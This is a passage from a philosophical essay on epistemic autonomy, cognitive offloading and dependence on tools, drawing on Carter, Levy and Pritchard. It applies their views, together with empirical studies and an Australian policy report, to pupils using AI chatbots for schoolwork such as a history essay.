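Levy also considers a more permissive view, on which heavy reliance might be acceptable even if some general-purpose capacities withered. He asks what would happen if today's information networks failed for a long time. Food, water, electricity and fuel all depend on them. Subsistence farmers and the few remaining hunter-gatherers would cope relatively well, but nearly everyone else would be in serious trouble, however sharp their minds were. Most people could not work out how to farm in time, just as Franklin's men could not work out how to live off the Arctic. Levy concludes that we should build redundancy into the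 networks, so that if one part fails another can take over, rather than try to rely on them less.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to preserve unaided skills as insurance against disaster, and it also applies to smaller failures. In *Brainpower*, Carter quotes Roger McKinlay's complaint that mountain-rescue teams are tired of looking for walkers with flat batteries, no sense of direction and no paper map. A better sense of direction would help these walkers, but so would the map, which is also a tool for offloading. For many people, a second tool is probably a more realistic safeguard than a skill they seldom practice.

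But redundancy doesn't answer Turner's worry, which arises while the devices are working. With a backup network, people would have to struggle with problems themselves even less often. Levy allows for this worry when he distinguishes the capacities people need from those it is important for them to develop.

### Autonomy that requires dependence

Carter and Levy have since written a book together, *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (2026), which argues that the kind of epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, and on tools and technology. They reject the ideal of acquiring knowledge self-sufficiently, which they associate with Descartes. According to the publisher's summary, people govern their own beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and the influence of others. The book applies this to subjects such as hijacked attention, nudging and artificial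 intelligence. MIT Press published it on 13 October 2026, and the University of Oxford project page links to a free copy.

If Carter and Levy are right, taking away all of someone's supports would leave them with less autonomy, just as taking away Otto's notebook would leave him less able to decide where to go and get there. This goes further than saying that autonomous people may accept help. Their position is also more conciliatory than the one in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, where Levy (2023) proposed replacing autonomy with intellectual interdependence. In their book, Carter and Levy keep the word "autonomy" but change what it involves.

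For Carter, this extends the 2018 view more than it revises it. He had already written in the *Synthese* paper that an autonomous thinker must rely on others, and in the line Turner quotes from the education paper, the person remains in charge of managing their devices. But while in 2018 he treated dependence on machines as harmful to autonomy, in 2026 he also treats it as something autonomy needs.

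The two positions are consistent, because needing some support doesn't mean that every support is good for you. A climber needs a rope, but she isn't climbing if the rope hauls her up the cliff. Carter would be revising his view if he now denied that people lose anything when a device takes away their chance to achieve something, but the book's general thesis doesn't commit him to that. Given the thesis, though, someone who objects to a device can no longer just point out that people depend on it, and has to say what the dependence prevents them from doing.

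## What the argument implies for AI tools in classrooms

Carter has published on AI, but his main work on it isn't about schools. The University of Glasgow's list of his publications includes papers on whether AI can have beliefs, on trustworthy AI and on who acts when an AI agent makes a decision, but no title mentions AI in education. His 2026 book with Levy discusses AI, and the publisher says their arguments have "ramifications for educators" but doesn't specify them. The 2018 paper predates ChatGPT, so applying the freedom to achieve to a pupil with a chatbot extends Carter's argument, and he might not accept every step.

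### Why a chatbot isn't a calculator

In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". The comparison is reassuring because calculators also met opposition and are now ordinary classroom equipment. In a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher*, 72% of respondents opposed giving them to seventh graders.

Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, argue that the comparison between chatbots and calculators fails. A calculator takes over only a routine part of a larger task, whereas a chatbot can do anything from proofreading a paragraph to writing the whole essay. It may therefore take over the analysis and invention that schools most want to teach. When it writes the essay, the pupil only writes a prompt and looks for errors.

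Much depends on how the pupil uses the AI tool. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading, in which someone strategically hands a discrete task to a tool, from what they call cognitive surrender, in which someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. A pupil who works out that she needs 15% of 340 and asks a chatbot for the figure has offloaded the arithmetic, whereas one who pastes in the whole word problem and copies out the reply has surrendered.

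Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from a test whose questions tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it more than half the time. Compared with people without AI, participants in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each question didn't remove the pattern.

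Shaw and Nave treat this pattern as the distinctive sign of surrender, but it doesn't show how carefully people thought before they agreed with the chatbot. Someone who sensibly relies on a usually accurate adviser will also do worse when the adviser is wrong. One of Carter's conditions for cognitive integration is that the person trusts the device by default, so a pupil who has surrendered to a chatbot can look just like one who has made it part of her own thinking. They differ in ownership, meaning that the second pupil has independent grounds for her trust and would probably notice if the chatbot went wrong.

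In *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a talk from April 2026, Pritchard predicts that AI, including chatbots, will become so embedded in students' work that it counts as part of their thinking. He thinks this will make things worse. Using AI will feel as natural as remembering and will often produce better results than students could, so they will be less inclined to develop their own memory and reasoning.

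Carter answers with the view he defended in 2018, that education should mainly develop intellectual character, which students can't offload even to a fully integrated chatbot. On this view, writing and discussion matter because they develop that character, and AI can be "at most, a tool in the service of this end".

So Pritchard sees integration as part of the problem, whereas Carter thinks it keeps dependence from damaging autonomy. Both could be right, since Carter's test concerns whether people govern the thinking they already do, and Pritchard is worried about abilities and traits that students have yet to develop. But Carter may not share Pritchard's view of what education is for. In 2021 he published *Educating for intellectual virtue: a critique from action guidance* with Ben Kotzee and Harvey Siegel.

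### One history essay

Suppose a teacher asks her class to choose a question about the English Civil War, find sources and argue for an answer. Hannah, one of her pupils, could use a chatbot to check her spelling, get a hint when she is stuck, choose her question and sources, or write the essay. Carter's work suggests asking whether she can still achieve what the task is for, whether she directs the inquiry, and whether the chatbot is integrated into her own thinking. He hasn't applied these tests to school essays, so the verdicts here apply his views but are not his own.

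| Use of the chatbot | Can she achieve what the task is for? | Does she direct the inquiry? | Is it integrated into her thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking spelling | Yes | Yes | Probably, if she knows what it tends to miss |
| Getting a hint | Yes, unless the hint gives the argument away | Yes | Probably not, if she seldom asks |
| Choosing the question and sources | Only in part | No | Possibly |
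| Writing the text | No | Possibly, if she decides what it argues | Possibly |

Spellcheckers are the easy case. Aylsworth and Castro (2024) point out in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?* that a student who uses one is still the author, because the thoughts and wording are hers.

The tests first give different results when the chatbot gives a hint. Suppose Hannah can't see why Parliament won, and the chatbot suggests looking at who controlled London and its money. She reads about this and decides it is a good explanation. The chatbot doesn't meet Carter's conditions for integration, because she has never used it for history before and is careful to check what it tells her. That does no harm, since his conditions are meant for devices that people depend on, and Hannah doesn't depend on this one.

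If Hannah let the chatbot choose the question, she would be handing over the judgment of what to look into next, even though she would still write every word. Carter's example of someone who has outsourced too much is a person who can't make that judgment without help, so Hannah would be in the same position as his Yelp user. This use of AI is common. Kelly and Burkell cite a 2025 survey of Canadian students in which 62% said they used AI to generate ideas, and they note that many people regard this as a responsible use.

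Hannah might use the chatbot expertly, knowing which topics it handles badly and checking that every source exists. Her use of it could then pass the integration test even though she wasn't directing the inquiry. Doing this for one essay won't stop her from learning to direct an inquiry, but she may never learn if she does it for every essay.

Aylsworth and Castro are stricter than Carter. They argue that students have a moral duty to respect their own humanity, which, following Kant, they take to be the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. Writing humanities papers develops this capacity, so students should generally avoid chatbots even for brainstorming and outlining. Carter's 2018 argument requires only that people weigh a restriction on autonomy against the gains, which could allow a pupil to use a chatbot to start writing. Aylsworth and Castro add that the duty depends on teachers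 setting papers worth writing.

Having the chatbot write the text seems the clearest failure. Aylsworth and Castro compare this to the case of Ray, a student who hasn't read the book he has to write about and types out an essay that his classmate Rosa dictates. Ray deserves no credit even though he typed every word, whereas Milton deserves all the credit for *Paradise Lost*, which he dictated.

Hannah could fall somewhere between Ray and Milton. Suppose she chooses the question, tells the chatbot what to argue and rejects two drafts because they leave out the Scots. She is directing much of the inquiry. If she also knows the chatbot's faults well, a defender of extended cognition could say that the essay is the work of a larger system that includes her, and so is partly her achievement. Her teacher would still be dissatisfied, because the essay was meant to teach pupils to build an argument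 from evidence, and Hannah hasn't practised that whether or not the chatbot is part of her mind.

When the tests give different results for a single piece of work, it therefore seems right to give most weight to its purpose. Over a whole school career, self-direction matters more, because a pupil could write every essay unaided on questions her teachers chose and still leave school unable to think of a question herself.

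### What students can do without the chatbot

The best-known evidence on chatbots and learning comes from a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some of the roughly 1,000 high-school students in the trial had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this access improved performance during practice by 48%, but that those students scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it.

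The trial also included a chatbot with guardrails, which gave students hints instead of full answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guardrails prevented the loss, and that students who had the unrestricted version didn't realise their later performance had suffered.

A trial can't show whether the same thing happens when students use chatbots of their own accord. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of it in ten years of records from the online mathematics platform ALEKS, covering 3.2 million learning interactions. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and manipulating it on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31.3% in high school, 26.9% in college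 and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth graders.

Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students had simply become more efficient, using 12.2 million response times from a college placement assessment on the same platform. Without supervision, students' times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. There was no detectable fall with a supervisor present, although more efficient students should have become faster there too.

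To find out what students had retained, they analysed 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement assessments. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, enough to lower a student's chance of getting a question right from 60% to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall. In unsupervised assessments the odds rose by 85%, as we would expect if students were getting answers from a chatbot.

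Rismanchian and colleagues didn't observe anyone using AI. The study times and test results come from different populations, so the data can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Even so, it is hard to explain without AI use why students got worse at word problems when supervised but better when unsupervised.

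Maier and colleagues note two drawbacks to the obvious remedy of giving students only a chatbot that offers hints. Withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners, and students can get around the restriction if they have access to another chatbot. In their own experiment, they left full answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them.

In the online experiment, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. A control group had no AI at any point. Everyone else practised with an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only on request. Between problems, some participants saw messages about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. Some earned more points for relying on the assistant less. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only general guidance, 5 with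 an intermediate result and 1 with the complete answer.

The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of success in the test by about half (1.51). Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points affected either outcome. The effect of the messages is encouraging from Carter's point of view, because the learners kept the choice and gained a better understanding of their own dependence. But fractions are a narrow topic, and we can't tell from the experiment whether people keep asking for less help once the messages stop.

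### Why unaided performance isn't autonomy

Each of these studies measures learning by how well people do without AI. Those scores are fairly good evidence about their freedom to achieve, at least in the topic tested, since a student who can't solve a word problem alone has lost an opportunity she might have had. They are much weaker evidence about autonomy. Somebody else wrote the questions, so a good score doesn't show that a student could find her own. It also doesn't show that she would catch a chatbot's mistake in a subject she knows less well.

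A test taken without tools also gives no credit for using tools well. For example, the diary keepers who cope best with Carter's memory virus would fail a test of unaided memory.

Shaw and Nave's experiments come closer to testing ownership, because their chatbot was sometimes wrong and people could notice. But the participants solved puzzles that someone else had set, and the experiments didn't measure what anyone learned. A better test for schools might be to let pupils choose a question, give them a chatbot with some planted errors, and see what they decide to check.

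### An Australian response

Schools can't wait for such a test, because nearly 80% of students in Australia already report using AI, according to Lodge and Loble (2026) in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*. They wrote the report for the Australian Network for Quality Digital Education, whose members come from education, government, industry and philanthropy, but it doesn't represent an agreed position of those members.

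Lodge and Loble draw on cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory. They call offloading beneficial when it removes work incidental to the lesson, such as checking grammar, because this frees the pupil to concentrate on structuring an argument. They call it detrimental when it removes the effort that builds lasting knowledge, as when a pupil asks AI to write an essay. They want teachers to show pupils which lower-order tasks to offload, to build in prompts for reflection, and to teach critical thinking within each subject. They also want teachers to have a say in choosing AI tools, and Australia's draft design standards for these tools to be adopted faster.

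This fits well with Carter's concern for achievement, since both approaches depend on what a task is for. A school therefore can't apply the distinction by listing permitted uses, because grammar is incidental to Hannah's history essay but may be the whole point of an exercise in her French class.

Lodge and Loble are particularly worried about disadvantaged students, because those with less knowledge and weaker study skills seem more likely to offload the wrong things. Carter and Pritchard's account of achievement suggests that a struggling pupil would also lose more than a confident one by taking the same shortcut.

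The prompts for reflection should help with ownership, for the same reason as the messages in Maier and colleagues' experiment. Lodge and Loble also describe a "cognitive mirror", an AI that plays a confused beginner so that the pupil must explain the topic to it. The pupil does the reasoning and gets some practice at judging whether what the AI says makes sense.

The recommendations do less to support self-direction. Lodge and Loble want pupils to learn to regulate their own learning, and one of the teaching methods they favor aims to make pupils gradually more independent. But most of their proposals leave teachers and designers to decide what pupils may offload. That is sensible for young children, and Kelly and Burkell would go further and keep AI out of complex tasks until the later stages of school. If Carter is right that autonomous people have to judge for themselves how far to rely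 on their tools, pupils also need to practice making that judgment before they leave school. Older pupils could choose what to offload in an essay like Hannah's and then defend the choice to their teacher.
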